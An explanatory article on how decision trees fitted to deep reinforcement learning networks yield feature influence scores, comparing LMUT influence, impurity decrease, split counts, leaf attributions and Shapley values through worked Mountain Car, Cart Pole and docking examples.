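# Feature Influence in Interpretable Trees as an Explanation of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies

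## Deep reinforcement learning policies and the trees that imitate them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the agent's actions. Such networks play games, move simulated robots and switch lines in simulated power grids, often very well, but it is hard to tell by inspecting them why they pick the actions they do. One way to study such a network is to train a decision tree to copy it, then score each input by how much the tree depends on it. Researchers call these scores feature influence or feature importance. The scores are easy to compute and read, but it is harder to determine how much they reveal about the network.

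### Mountain Car

Mountain Car, a standard toy problem, is enough to introduce the vocabulary. The documentation for Gymnasium, a library of test tasks, traces the problem to Andrew Moore's 1990 PhD thesis. A car sits in a valley and has to reach a flag on top of the hill to its right.

The state is the situation the agent faces at a given moment. Here it consists of two numbers, the car's position (between -1.2 and 0.6) and its velocity (between -0.07 and 0.07). Each of these named inputs is a feature. The agent has three actions: accelerate left, do nothing, accelerate right. With the actions numbered 0, 1 and 2, each time step updates the state like this:

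$$v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.001\,(a_t - 1) - 0.0025\cos(3x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + v_{t+1}$$

The engine can add at most 0.001 to the velocity in one step, while the slope can take away up to 0.0025. So a car that starts at rest near the bottom and only pushes right will stall partway up. It has to back up the left hill first and gain speed on the way down.

The agent receives a reward of -1 for every step until the car passes position 0.5 or the episode reaches its limit of 200 steps. An agent that needs 100 steps scores -100.

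A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. The Q value of an action in a state is the total future reward to expect after taking that action there and following the policy from then on:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\right]$$

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In Mountain Car, all Q values are negative, and values closer to zero mean that the flag is fewer steps away. A Deep Q-Network, or DQN, is a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs one Q value per action. The policy chooses the action with the highest Q value. Subtracting the state's value from a Q value gives the action advantage, which measures how much better or worse the action is than the policy's average return from that state.

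### Why the weights do not tell

A network for Mountain Car has only two inputs and three outputs, but the layers of hidden units between them make it hard to see which input matters. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function, and the next layer does the same with the results. The power-grid policy trained in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) has two hidden layers of 256 units each, which is small by current standards. A network of that shape for Mountain Car would have about 67,000 adjustable parameters.

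Velocity's influence depends on the function that the whole network computes, and the weights attached to velocity are a poor guide to that function. If two otherwise identical hidden units each have a weight of 100 on velocity, and the next layer adds one and subtracts the other, the two large weights contribute nothing. Velocity also never exceeds 0.07 while position spans 1.8, so equal weights on the two have very unequal effects. And many common units output zero over part of their range, so a weight can matter in some states and have no effect in others.

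### Regression trees

A regression tree predicts a number through a series of yes-or-no tests, called splits. The top node compares one feature of the state with a threshold ("is velocity below 0?"), and the answer determines which of two branches the state follows. The next node applies another test, perhaps to a different feature. The state eventually reaches a leaf, which stores the prediction. In the simplest trees, the prediction is the average target value of the training examples that reached that leaf.

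To grow a tree, an algorithm looks for splits that put similar target values together. It measures similarity by variance, the average squared distance of the values from their mean. Take four states, with invented Q values for the action "accelerate right":

| State | Position | Velocity | Q value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | -0.9 | -0.02 | -36 |
| B | -0.6 | 0.04 | -24 |
| C | -0.2 | 0.05 | -12 |
| D | 0.0 | -0.01 | -40 |

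The mean is -28 and the variance is 120. Splitting at velocity 0 puts A and D on one side (variance 4) and B and C on the other (variance 36). Each side holds half the states, so the weighted average is 20, and the split has reduced the variance by 100. The best that any threshold on position can do is to separate D from the rest, which leaves a weighted variance of 72, a reduction of 48. The algorithm therefore splits on velocity. In general, for a node with *n* examples whose children *c* receive $n_c$ each, the variance reduction is

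$$\text{var} - \sum_c \frac{n_c}{n}\,\text{var}_c$$

The algorithm then repeats the search in each child node until the leaves are pure enough or the tree reaches a size limit. The procedure is greedy, meaning it takes the best split available at each step and never goes back to check whether a worse first split would have allowed a better tree. In the node that holds B and C, a threshold on position and a threshold on velocity would separate the two states equally well, and the algorithm picks one of these thresholds.

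When the target is an action label instead of a number, the algorithm usually replaces variance with the Gini index, $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the share of examples in the node with label *k*. The index is zero when all the labels are the same. A leaf can also hold a small linear formula in the features instead of a constant. With such a leaf model, one leaf can cover a sloping stretch of the function that would otherwise need many constant leaves.

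A tree for Mountain Car can be read as a set of rules. *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (Liu, Schulte and colleagues, 2018) lists a few rules from a tree fitted to a DQN. One covers states in which the car is moving slowly leftward on the left hill. Accelerating right has the highest average Q value there, -29.4, which makes sense, since the car has almost stopped and is about to roll back down. In another, the car is approaching the top of the same hill at a higher leftward speed. Accelerating left has the highest average there, -25.2, because the extra height will give the car more speed on the way down.

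### Imitating the network

Mimic learning takes a trained network that already works, called the teacher, and fits a tree to copy it, called the mimic tree. This involves collecting a set of states, running the teacher on each and recording its output, and fitting a tree to the resulting pairs. The recorded output can be the action the teacher takes or the Q values behind that choice, which contain more information. A tree can also be grown directly by reinforcement learning, without a network.

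Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, give a recent example of the plain version. They used trained networks to generate a large set of state-action pairs and fitted an off-the-shelf decision tree to them. On Mountain Car, the DQN teacher scored -101 ± 10 and the tree -102 ± 11, so their scores are hard to tell apart. The tree grew to no more than 340 leaves even when the limit was 2,048, but 340 rules are still a lot to read for a problem with two features. This is one reason to want a summary that gives one score per feature.

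The training states usually come from the teacher's own runs, and a good teacher rarely reaches bad states. A tree trained only on these runs has no examples of how to recover from its own small errors. The procedure in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by adding states from both the tree's and the teacher's runs to the training data in each round.

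Methods for extracting a tree from a neural network are older than deep learning. In 1996, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm for networks that classify examples. TREPAN uses the network as an oracle that can label any input, so it can generate new examples where real data are scarce, as they are near the bottom of an ordinary tree. On four data sets, trees with at most 15 internal nodes agreed with the network on between 86% and 96% of test examples, a measure called fidelity. Trees entered reinforcement learning separately. McCallum's *Learning to Use Selective Attention and Short-Term Memory in Sequential Tasks* (1996) introduced U-Tree, which learns to act by growing a tree that distinguishes only the states it needs to for the task, and demonstrated it on a simulated highway. Uther and Veloso's *Tree Based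 Discretization for Continuous State Space Reinforcement Learning* (1998) extended U-Tree to continuous features such as position and velocity. Neither method imitates a trained network. In 2018, Liu and colleagues combined the two approaches by fitting a U-tree with linear leaf models, the Linear Model U-Tree (LMUT), to the Q values of a deep network. They believed theirs was the first framework for mimicking deep Q functions, and they proposed an influence score to go with it.

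Imitation soon became the usual approach. Puiutta and Veith (2020) surveyed the field in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and found that most methods mimic and simplify a complex model, while fewer build a simple one from the start. This difference affects what a score means. If the tree itself drives the car, an explanation of the tree directly explains how the car is driven, but if the network drives, the tree is a second model, and whatever we learn from it has to be related back to the network.

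### What "important" can mean

Suppose someone reports that velocity is the most important feature in Mountain Car. This could be a claim about the task, that no policy can do well without information about velocity. It could be a claim about the tree, that its splits and leaf models use velocity heavily. Or it could be a claim about the teacher, that this particular network's output depends on velocity. People confuse these claims without noticing, but one can be true when another is false.

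Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, sort out the general confusion by asking what it would mean for a feature to have no importance at all. Under a risk-based notion, a feature is irrelevant if the best model without it does as well as the best model with it. That corresponds roughly to the claim about the task. Under a statistical notion, it is irrelevant if it carries no information about the outcome, either alone or once the other features are known. A causal notion concerns what would happen to the outcome if someone intervened on the feature in the world. What they call functional relevance concerns only a given function *f*, such as a trained network. Feature *j* is globally irrelevant to *f* if changing it while holding all other features fixed never changes the output, in other words if

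$$\sup_{x,\,x'\,:\,x_{-j} = x'_{-j}} |f(x) - f(x')| = 0$$

where $x_{-j}$ stands for all the features except *j*.

In the rest of this discussion, a model relies on a feature if changing that feature alone changes the model's output. This intervention is easy to perform on a trained network. For example, we can keep the car's position at -0.5, change its velocity from 0.03 to -0.03, and compare the Q values.

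The "output" here can be the Q values or the chosen action. Changing the position might shift all three Q values by the same amount, because the flag is now further off, without changing the chosen action. Position then affects the network's value estimates in that state but not its behaviour. The same distinction arises in work on Shapley values, which measure a feature's average contribution to an output over all the orders in which one could reveal the features. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) concludes that explaining a value function accounts for neither an agent's behaviour nor its performance, and that explaining a policy accounts for the agent's behaviour but not its performance. A follow-up, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), treats behaviour, outcomes and predictions as separate things to explain.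 In its taxi example, the passenger's location dominates the explanation of behaviour in one situation, and in another the passenger's location and the destination matter about equally.

For most purposes, reliance on a feature matters only on or near the states the policy visits, but the formal definition covers every combination of feature values, including some that never occur. A Mountain Car that hits the left wall loses all its velocity, so it is never at position -1.2 and still moving left. A network could respond sharply to velocity there without affecting how it drives the car.

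A model can also rely on a variable more or less heavily. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure this by shuffling the variable's values across examples and dividing the model's new error by the old. A ratio of 2 means the error doubled, and 1 means it stayed the same. For a policy network, one can count changed actions instead of errors, as *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) does. One can also remove an input's connections and see how the policy's results change.

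A small change to Mountain Car shows that one of the three claims can be true of a feature while the others are false. If a third feature repeated the velocity in other units, training could produce a network that uses the original and ignores the copy. The two features match in every visited state, so a tree fitted to the network's outputs can split on the copy and fit them just as well. The copy will then have a high influence score in the tree and the original possibly zero, the reverse of their influence on the network. To do the task, an agent needs only one of the two velocity features, and it can be either.

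Most people who look up an influence score want to know what the teacher relies on, but the score directly measures only how the tree uses its features. Concluding that the teacher uses them the same way takes a further argument or test, because good imitation alone isn't enough to show it. The copied-velocity case is contrived, but Dmitruka and Freivalds found something similar in their power grid, where different features ranked first for the network and for the tree that imitated it.

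### Features need names

These explanations assume that each input means something on its own. Position, velocity and the load on a particular power line do, but single pixels mostly don't. For the game Flappy Bird, Liu and colleagues gave their tree images of 80 by 80 pixels, so each image had 6,400 features. A high score for one pixel identifies a spot on the screen, but a person still has to work out what tends to be there. Puiutta and Veith point to a similar restriction in a method that imitates networks with readable programs, which its developers had tested only on symbolic inputs.

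Sometimes a person can design a better feature by hand. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), where the task is to balance an inverted pendulum, a hand-made measure of the pole's "urgency" let a tree seven levels deep approximate diagonal decision boundaries that would otherwise need a deeper tree. The feature makes the tree easier to read, but if the teacher network never received it as an input, nobody can test how the network responds to changing only that feature.

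Text is harder still, because an agent built on a language model receives a sequence of word fragments, and the fortieth fragment means different things in different messages, so a split on it would be useless. Someone would first have to define features of the text, such as whether a message contains a web address or a request for money, and compute them for every input. The tree could then score only those features. Testing how much the teacher relies on one of them would mean rewriting the message so that nothing else changes, which is difficult.

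## How influence scores are computed from splits and leaf models

Once the features have names, computing an influence score takes two steps. An algorithm grows a mimic tree on the network's outputs, and a formula then adds up, for each feature, how much the splits on that feature achieved. Every number in the formula comes from training the tree, so this section describes training first. The description follows the LMUT of Liu and colleagues, with some later changes.

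### Collecting the states

Liu and colleagues tried two sources of training data. In experience training, they recorded every state and action from the network's training, fed this record into the finished network, and used its Q values as the targets for the tree. For Mountain Car, the record held 150,000 examples. Someone who only has the finished network often can't get such a record. Storing it also takes a lot of memory, and 32 gigabytes had room for only 20,000 examples from Flappy Bird. The record also contains many poor actions from when the network still played badly.

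In active play, the trained network supplies data while the tree grows. At each step, the procedure picks an action, gets the network's Q value for it, carries it out, and stores the state, action, reward, next state and Q value as one transition. It picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise the one that looks best. ε falls from 1 to 0 during the process, so the states shift from those reached by random play to those reached by competent play. Liu and colleagues trained on 30,000 such transitions.

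The source of the data affects both the tree and the scores. The influence formula uses the variance of the Q values over the states the procedure collected, and random driving reaches different states than good driving does.

### Growing the tree

LMUT builds a separate tree for each action, so Mountain Car gets three. Each tree starts out as a single leaf with a linear formula in the features:

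$$Q^{UT}(x) = w_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_j x_j$$

Transitions arrive in batches. The procedure passes each one down the tree for its action and stores it at the leaf where it ends up. It then adjusts the leaf's weights by stochastic gradient descent, which means taking the stored transitions one at a time, comparing the leaf's prediction with the network's Q value $\hat{Q}$, and nudging every weight in the direction that shrinks the error:

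$$w_j \leftarrow w_j + \alpha\,(\hat{Q} - Q^{UT})\,x_j$$

The step size α controls how big the nudges are. (The published pseudocode has a plus sign in front of the gradient of the squared error, which would make the error grow if someone implemented it literally. The step above is the usual descent.)

When these updates stop improving a leaf enough, the procedure looks for the split that most reduces the variance of the network's Q values, as in an ordinary regression tree. Green and Sheppard's *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning* specifies that it tries thresholds halfway between neighbouring values of a feature. Each leaf can split at most once per batch. The two children inherit the parent's weights and keep updating them, each on its own share of the transitions.

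Liu and colleagues considered other ways of choosing the split. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the whole distribution of Q values in the two groups, but it requires computation that grows with the square of the number of states. The variance test worked well, and its computation grows linearly with the number of states. They also considered picking the split that most improves the parent's linear formula, but earlier work had found that this gives less intelligible trees.

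The variance test can inflate a feature's influence score. It measures how spread out the Q values are, including the spread that the linear formula already predicts. Suppose that in some leaf Q rises steeply and linearly with velocity and also has a small kink in position. The linear formula fits the slope, and the remaining error comes from the kink. But if the velocities are evenly spread, splitting at the middle velocity removes up to 75% of the variance, so the test will split on velocity. Both children still contain the kink, so the split raises velocity's score without reducing the error.

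When Green and Sheppard implemented the method, inherited weights performed very badly, so they gave each new leaf small positive random weights and trained those from scratch. This works only if the leaf has enough data, so they required at least 20 states per weight, or 60 per leaf for Mountain Car. Liu and colleagues had not defined how they chose the error threshold above which a leaf splits. Green and Sheppard therefore added random noise to the network's Q values until its play got worse, and set the threshold to roughly the mean squared noise that the network could still withstand. The thresholds ranged from 0.019 for a network that balances a pole on a cart (Cart Pole) to 3,926 for one that drives the Mountain Car.

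After training, the researchers also ran fresh transitions through each tree and pruned any branch whose leaves predicted the Q values worse than the linear formula at the top of that branch. For one Cart Pole network, this reduced the average number of leaves from 121 to 64. Pruning a split also removes a term from some feature's influence score, so pruning affects the scores, as do the thresholds.

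### The influence formula

For a node *N* that splits on feature *f*, Liu and colleagues define the influence of *f* at that node as

$$\text{Inf}_f^N = (1 + s_{Nf})\left(\text{var}_N - \sum_c \frac{n_c}{n}\,\text{var}_c\right), \qquad s_{Nf} = \frac{w_{Nf}^2}{w_{N1}^2 + \dots + w_{NJ}^2}$$

The second bracket is the variance reduction of the split, as for any regression tree, with the network's Q values as the targets.

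The first bracket depends on the weights in the linear formula. $w_{Nf}$ is the weight of feature *f* at node *N*, and $s_{Nf}$ is that feature's share of the squared weights of all *J* features. The share lies between 0 and 1, so the bracket lies between 1 and 2. It leaves a split's variance reduction unchanged if the split feature has no weight and doubles it if that feature has all the weight.

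The feature's overall score is the sum over all nodes that split on it:

$$\text{Inf}_f = \sum_{N \text{ splits on } f} \text{Inf}_f^N$$

This score is global, so it describes the whole tree rather than any particular decision. A split can't increase the size-weighted variance, so no term is negative, and a high score for velocity doesn't show whether moving faster raises or lowers the Q value.

In the formula, $w_{Nf}$ most naturally means the weight that the node had when it was last a leaf, since a node no longer predicts anything once it has split. On this reading, the score doesn't use the linear formulas in the final leaves at all, even though they make all of the tree's predictions.

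The definition also doesn't specify how to combine scores from several trees. Mountain Car has three trees, one for each action, but Liu and colleagues publish a single score per feature. Adding the raw scores would give the most weight to the action with the most widely spread Q values, while averaging each tree's percentages would weight the actions equally.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, the root of a tree for one action holds 100 states whose Q values have a variance of 100. The root splits on velocity into a group of 60 states with variance 30 and a group of 40 with variance 50. The group of 60 then splits on position into two groups of 30, with variances 10 and 14. The group of 40 is a leaf.

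| Node | Splits on | Weighted variance after the split | Reduction | Weight of velocity | Weight of position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root, 100 states | velocity | 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 50 = 38 | 100 − 38 = 62 | 3 | 4 |
| Child, 60 states | position | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 14 = 12 | 30 − 12 = 18 | 1 | 2 |

At the root, velocity's share of the squared weights is 9/25, and in the child, position's share is 4/5. The scores are therefore

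$$\text{Inf}_{\text{velocity}} = \left(1 + \tfrac{9}{25}\right) \times 62 = 84.32, \qquad \text{Inf}_{\text{position}} = \left(1 + \tfrac{4}{5}\right) \times 18 = 32.4$$

Velocity gets 84.32 out of a total of 116.72, or 72%.

### Node size, units and missing splits

The example is small enough to show some properties of the formula that the paper does not discuss. They are derived here from the arithmetic.

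**Each node's score counts in full, however few states reach the node.** The split on position applies to only 60 of the 100 states. Multiplying each node's score by the fraction of states that reach it would reduce position's score to 0.6 × 32.4 = 19.44 and raise velocity's share of the total score to 81%. The difference can be much larger in a deep tree, where a split among 6 of 10,000 states adds as much as a split among 6,000 if the variance reduction and the weights are the same. The reductions can also add up to more than the root's variance. If splitting the group of 40 also reduced its variance from 50 to 0, the reductions would total 62 + 18 + 50 = 130, compared with a variance of 100 at the root.

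The scores depend on the units in which features are measured. If position is measured in units ten times smaller, its values become ten times larger, so its weights must become ten times smaller (0.4 and 0.2) to keep the predictions the same. The splits still separate the same states, but velocity's score rises to 122.9 and position's falls to 18.7, which raises velocity's share from 72% to 87%. With units ten times larger than the original, velocity's share would be 63%. Because the first bracket stays between 1 and 2, no choice of units can move the share much outside the range of 63% to 87%, but a change of units can still reverse the ranking of two features with similar scores.

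Feature scale would affect the influence scores in Mountain Car if the features were used as Gymnasium supplies them. Velocity's range is about 13 times narrower than position's, so velocity needs a weight about 13 times as large to have the same effect across its range. Its share of the squared weights would then be over 99%, and each split on velocity would count almost double only because of the choice of scale. Rescaling the features to a common spread before training prevents this.

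**A feature that the tree never splits on scores zero, whatever its weight in the leaves.** If training had stopped after the first split, position would have scored zero, although its weight at the root was larger than velocity's. If the network's Q value were an exact linear function of both features, a single leaf could copy it perfectly, and both features would score zero because there would be no splits. This is awkward for a tree with linear leaves, because those leaves are meant to reduce the number of splits needed.

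### Impurity decrease and split counts

The table compares several other scores that can be computed from the same tree. For scores that cover the whole tree, it also gives velocity's share in the worked example.

| Score | What it covers | Sign | Velocity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMUT influence | whole tree | no | 72% |
| Size-weighted impurity decrease | whole tree | no | 85% |
| Split count | whole tree | no | 50% |
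| Leaf-coefficient attribution | one decision | yes | varies by state |
| Path attribution | one decision | yes | varies by state |
| Shapley value | one decision | yes | varies by state |
| Average size of the Shapley values | whole tree | no | 75% |

The standard choice in software is size-weighted impurity decrease. Impurity is the general name for whatever a split is meant to reduce, such as variance or the Gini index. Louppe (2014), in *Understanding Random Forests*, gives the formula for a forest of many trees. For a single tree it comes down to

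$$\text{Imp}_f = \sum_{t \text{ splits on } f} \frac{N_t}{N}\,\Delta i(t)$$

where $N_t$ of the *N* training examples reach node *t* and $\Delta i(t)$ is the impurity decrease there. The documentation of scikit-learn, a popular Python library, defines its feature importance as this kind of total, normalised across the features. In the worked example, velocity gets 62 and position gets 0.6 × 18 = 10.8, so velocity's share is 85%.

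Because the splits' contributions are weighted by size, the impurities of the intermediate nodes cancel when the contributions are added up. The total is the impurity at the root minus the average impurity in the leaves, which here is 100 − 27.2 = 72.8, equal to 62 + 10.8. Each feature's score is therefore its part of the variance explained by the tree's splits. The LMUT score can't be interpreted this way.

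Both scores are zero for a feature that the tree never splits on. Leo Breiman and his co-authors anticipated this problem in 1984, when they first defined importance for single trees. As Louppe explains, their version finds the split on feature *f* at every node that would best mimic the tree's actual split, and credits *f* with the impurity decrease of that surrogate split. In the earlier example with a copied velocity feature, the surrogate would match the real split exactly, so the original and the copy would get equal credit. Breiman later dropped surrogates for forests, where each node's split is chosen from a random subset of the features, so a feature that is passed over in one tree may be used in another. A single mimic tree has neither safeguard, so it can hide a feature that would have done almost as well as the one it used.

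A simpler method is to count splits. The documentation of XGBoost, a library for large ensembles of trees, lists a score called Frequency, the percentage of splits that use a feature. In the example, velocity and position have one split each, so each gets 50%, even though one split removed far more variance than the other. The library also offers Gain, based on how much a feature's splits improve the model, and Cover, based on how many observations those splits concern. If Cover counted the states that pass through each split, velocity would get 100 and position 60.

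All of these scores can go down when a feature's effect goes up. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows this with two trees that predict a patient's risk from fever and cough, with equal numbers of patients in each of the four symptom combinations. In model A, the risk is 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. Model B is the same except that a cough adds 10 to the risk, so cough matters more in model B.

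Model A splits on fever first and then on cough. The size-weighted impurity decrease is 400 for fever and 800 for cough. In model B, cough separates the patients better than fever does, so it moves to the top of the tree, and the scores become 625 for cough and 800 for fever. Cough's effect has grown, but its score has fallen and is now lower than fever's. Split counts have the same flaw, because each tree tests its lower feature in both branches and its top feature only once. Because the two symptoms interact, most of the variance can't be removed until the tree has split on one of them, so the lower feature gets the higher score.

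The LMUT formula does worse on this example. Without size weights, the variance reduction for cough is 1,600 in model A and 625 in model B. The weight bracket can at most double a score, so whatever the linear weights are, cough gets at least 1,600 in model A and at most 1,250 in model B. Fever gets at least 1,600 in model B, so no choice of weights can put the two features in the right order there.

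### Attributions from leaf coefficients

An operator watching an agent may want to know why it took its last action, which a global score can't explain. In *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2021) built a tree for this purpose, using as its teacher a network that steers a vessel to its berth in a simulation of Trondheim harbour. The tree runs alongside the network and, at every step, attributes the outputs to features such as the distance to the berth, the vessel's velocity and the position of the nearest obstacle.

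The attribution uses only the linear formula in the leaf that the current state reaches. For feature *f* it is

$$I_f = \frac{w_f x_f}{\sum_j |w_j x_j|}$$

Suppose a leaf has a weight of 3 on velocity and 2 on position, and the state has velocity −2 and position 1 in rescaled units. The products are −6 and 2, so velocity has a score of −0.75 and lowers the output, while position has a score of +0.25 and raises it. In another state in the same leaf, with velocity +2, velocity's score would be +0.75.

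A feature's score doesn't depend on its units, because the weight shrinks by the same factor as the value grows, but it does depend on where zero is. A Mountain Car at position 0 gets a position score of zero, however large the weight. If we measured position from the flag at 0.5 instead, the same car would be at −0.5 and would get a non-zero score, while the constant term would change to keep the prediction the same. In the docking task, the distance features fall to zero at the berth, so their scores tend to shrink on arrival compared with those of features that stay away from zero, even if the thrusters still respond strongly to distance.

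Gjærum and colleagues point out that the attribution leaves out the constant term, so a leaf with a constant prediction yields no attribution. It also leaves out the path by which the state reached the leaf. They think the path should probably count, but warn that including it takes care because trees can contain irrelevant splits. In the worked example, states reach the 40-state leaf because of their velocity, but velocity would score zero for all of them if the leaf's formula gave it no weight.

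The vessel has five control outputs, such as the force and angle of each rear thruster. A single tree covers all of them, with one linear formula per output in every leaf. To get one score per feature, Gjærum and colleagues add up the absolute values over the outputs:

$$I^f = \sum_{a} |I^f_a|$$

The result still describes a single decision, but it no longer has a sign. The features are then merged into four groups so that operators can read the display quickly: distance, velocity, obstacle and heading.

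They also changed how the tree grows. The algorithm tries distance and heading first, then the obstacle features, and only then the velocities, rather than searching all the features at every node. This order is meant to match the logic of a guidance system, and it cut the time to build a 50-leaf tree from 171 seconds to 118. It doesn't directly harm an attribution that uses only the leaves, but it would undermine a score based on splits. Velocity would get fewer chances to split, so its low score would partly reflect a decision the designers made before they saw any data.

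### Shapley values on a tree

One can also explain a single decision by following its path through the tree. Lundberg and colleagues describe a method by Saabas that starts with the average output at the root and credits each change in the average to the feature the tree just split on. For a patient with both symptoms in model A, the average goes from 20 to 40 after the fever split and from 40 to 80 after the cough split. Fever gets 20 and cough gets 40 because the tree splits on fever first, even though the two symptoms play identical roles in the model.

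Shapley values remove this dependence by averaging over every order in which the features could be revealed. With *M* features in all, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{k!\,(M-1-k)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f_x(S+i) - f_x(S)\bigr]$$

*S* is a set of *k* features already revealed, and the sum runs over every such set that leaves out *i*. $S+i$ is the same set with *i* added, and $f_x(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The bracketed term is the change in expected output from revealing *i* after the features in *S*, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly those features come before *i*. Both symptoms have a score of 30 in model A, while cough has 35 and fever 30 in model B.

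Lundberg and colleagues compute $f_x(S)$ by sending the state down the tree. If a node splits on a known feature, the state follows the branch that matches the feature's value. Otherwise it follows both branches, and the two results are averaged, weighted by the number of training examples in each branch.

The worked example can illustrate this if each leaf predicts a constant. The variances determine the differences between the leaf averages. With the overall average set to −30, the leaf averages are −19.33 for high velocity and high position, −27.81 for high velocity and low position, and −39.64 for low velocity. For a state with high velocity and high position, the tree therefore predicts −19.33.

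| Known features | Expected output |
|---|---|
| none | −30.00 |
| velocity | −23.57 |
| position | 0.6 × (−19.33) + 0.4 × (−39.64) = −27.45 |
| both | −19.33 |

Revealing velocity first adds 6.43, and revealing it second adds 8.12, so its Shapley value is the average, 7.28. Position's Shapley value is 3.39. The two values sum to 10.67, the difference between this state's prediction and the overall average. Lundberg and colleagues call this property local accuracy. Shapley values also have consistency, which the other scores lacked in the cough example. Consistency means that a feature's value never goes down when the model changes so that the feature has a larger effect.

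A feature can have a non-zero Shapley value even if the tree didn't test it on the way to a decision. For example, a state with low velocity and high position goes straight to the 40-state leaf, and the tree never checks its position. Yet position gets a Shapley value of +1.27, because in the order where position comes first, velocity is still unknown and part of the calculation runs through the other branch.

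A Shapley value applies to one decision and has a sign. Averaging the absolute values over many states gives a global score but loses the sign. In the example, velocity's global score is 75% if half of the low-velocity states also have a high position.

Computing the formula directly means going through every subset of the features, and the number of subsets doubles with each new feature. This is easy for Mountain Car but infeasible for the 6,400 pixels of Flappy Bird. Lundberg and colleagues' Tree SHAP algorithm handles all the subsets in a single pass down the tree. At each branch, it tracks the proportion of subsets of each size that would go that way, since the fraction in the formula depends on subset size. For *T* trees with at most *L* leaves and depth *D*, this reduces the work from order $TL2^M$ to $TLD^2$. Explaining an ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 features took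 0.08 seconds. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) built a general tool for explaining trees around the algorithm, and *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduced the time for exact values to linear. As published in 2018, Tree SHAP works with trees that have a single number in each leaf. An LMUT has a formula there instead, so applying the method would also require choosing values for the unknown features in that formula.

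An "exact" influence score is exact only for a particular definition of an unknown feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out the main options. The interventional definition replaces the unknown features with values drawn from a reference set, regardless of the known ones. The conditional definition averages only over cases that match the known features. The two give the same result only when the features are independent, and the features of a moving car or vessel rarely are.

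The copied velocity feature shows how much the scores can depend on this choice. Suppose a tree splits only on the copy. Under the interventional definition, the original gets zero because changing it alone never changes the tree's output. Under the conditional definition, the original and the copy provide the same information, so each gets half the credit. Tree SHAP, which sends the state down the tree, gives the original zero because no node splits on it. If the network uses the original and ignores the copy, none of these scores correctly describes the network.

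## What the scores have shown in trained agents

Researchers have applied these scores to networks that play simple games, value shots in ice hockey, dock a ship and steer a team of simulated drones. They mostly judged a score correct if it made sense to people who know the task.

### Mountain Car and Cart Pole

The first scores came from the LMUTs that Liu and colleagues fitted to DQNs in 2018. One DQN played Mountain Car, and another played Cart Pole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. The last column of the table gives each score as a share of the total for its task.

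| Task | Feature | Influence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | velocity | 376.86 | 68.8% |
| Mountain Car | position | 171.28 | 31.2% |
| Cart Pole | pole angle | 30,541.54 | 62.6% |
| Cart Pole | cart velocity | 8,087.68 | 16.6% |
| Cart Pole | cart position | 7,171.71 | 14.7% |
| Cart Pole | pole velocity at the tip | 2,953.73 | 6.1% |

The raw numbers are only comparable within a task, because they are in squared units of Q value and the Q values have different spreads in the two tasks.

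Liu and colleagues' evidence for the scores is that the top feature in each task matches the common understanding of that task. This is weak evidence because the tasks have only two and four features, so a random ranking would get both top features right one time in eight.

The linear weights in the formula did not decide which feature ranked first in Mountain Car or Cart Pole. The bracketed weight lies between 1 and 2, so a feature's total variance reduction is between half its score and its full score. In Mountain Car, velocity's splits therefore reduced variance by at least 188 and position's by at most 171, so velocity would rank first even without the weights. By the same calculation, pole angle would stay first in Cart Pole and pole velocity last, but cart velocity and cart position could swap places.

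Last place for pole velocity is hard to square with how controllers balance poles. For a nearly upright pole with tilt θ, a simplified equation of motion is

$$\ddot{\theta} = a\theta - bu$$

where *u* is the push in the direction of the tilt and *a* and *b* are positive constants. Gravity pulls the pole further over, and the push moves the cart back under it. If the controller uses only the angle, with $u = k\theta$, the equation becomes

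$$\ddot{\theta} = -(bk - a)\,\theta$$

For a large enough *k*, this describes frictionless swinging, so the pole rocks back and forth without settling. Including pole velocity in the rule, $u = k\theta + d\dot{\theta}$, adds the term $-bd\dot{\theta}$, which works like friction and brings the pole to rest. Cart Pole allows only pushes of a fixed strength, but choosing their direction well also requires the pole's angle and velocity.

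*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* makes the same point about a similar pendulum. It says the standard controller combines the angle with its rate of change, and concludes from a map of its own tree's decisions that the tree prioritises angular velocity. This support is weak because the paper came out of a master's seminar, the map covers only states where the cart is at rest in the middle of the track, and the tree had a hand-made feature that already combined the angle and the angular velocity. The paper also reports both that the pole swings by about 0.5 radians and that it stays within a limit of 0.209, which contradict each other.

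Liu and colleagues' observations give mixed support for ranking pole angle first. In the three Cart Pole rules they publish, the better push is always in the direction of the tilt, whichever way the pole is moving, which fits that ranking. But they also watched competing trees play and found that these trees tend to choose poor actions when the pole tilts to one side at high velocity, so pole velocity evidently matters in those states.

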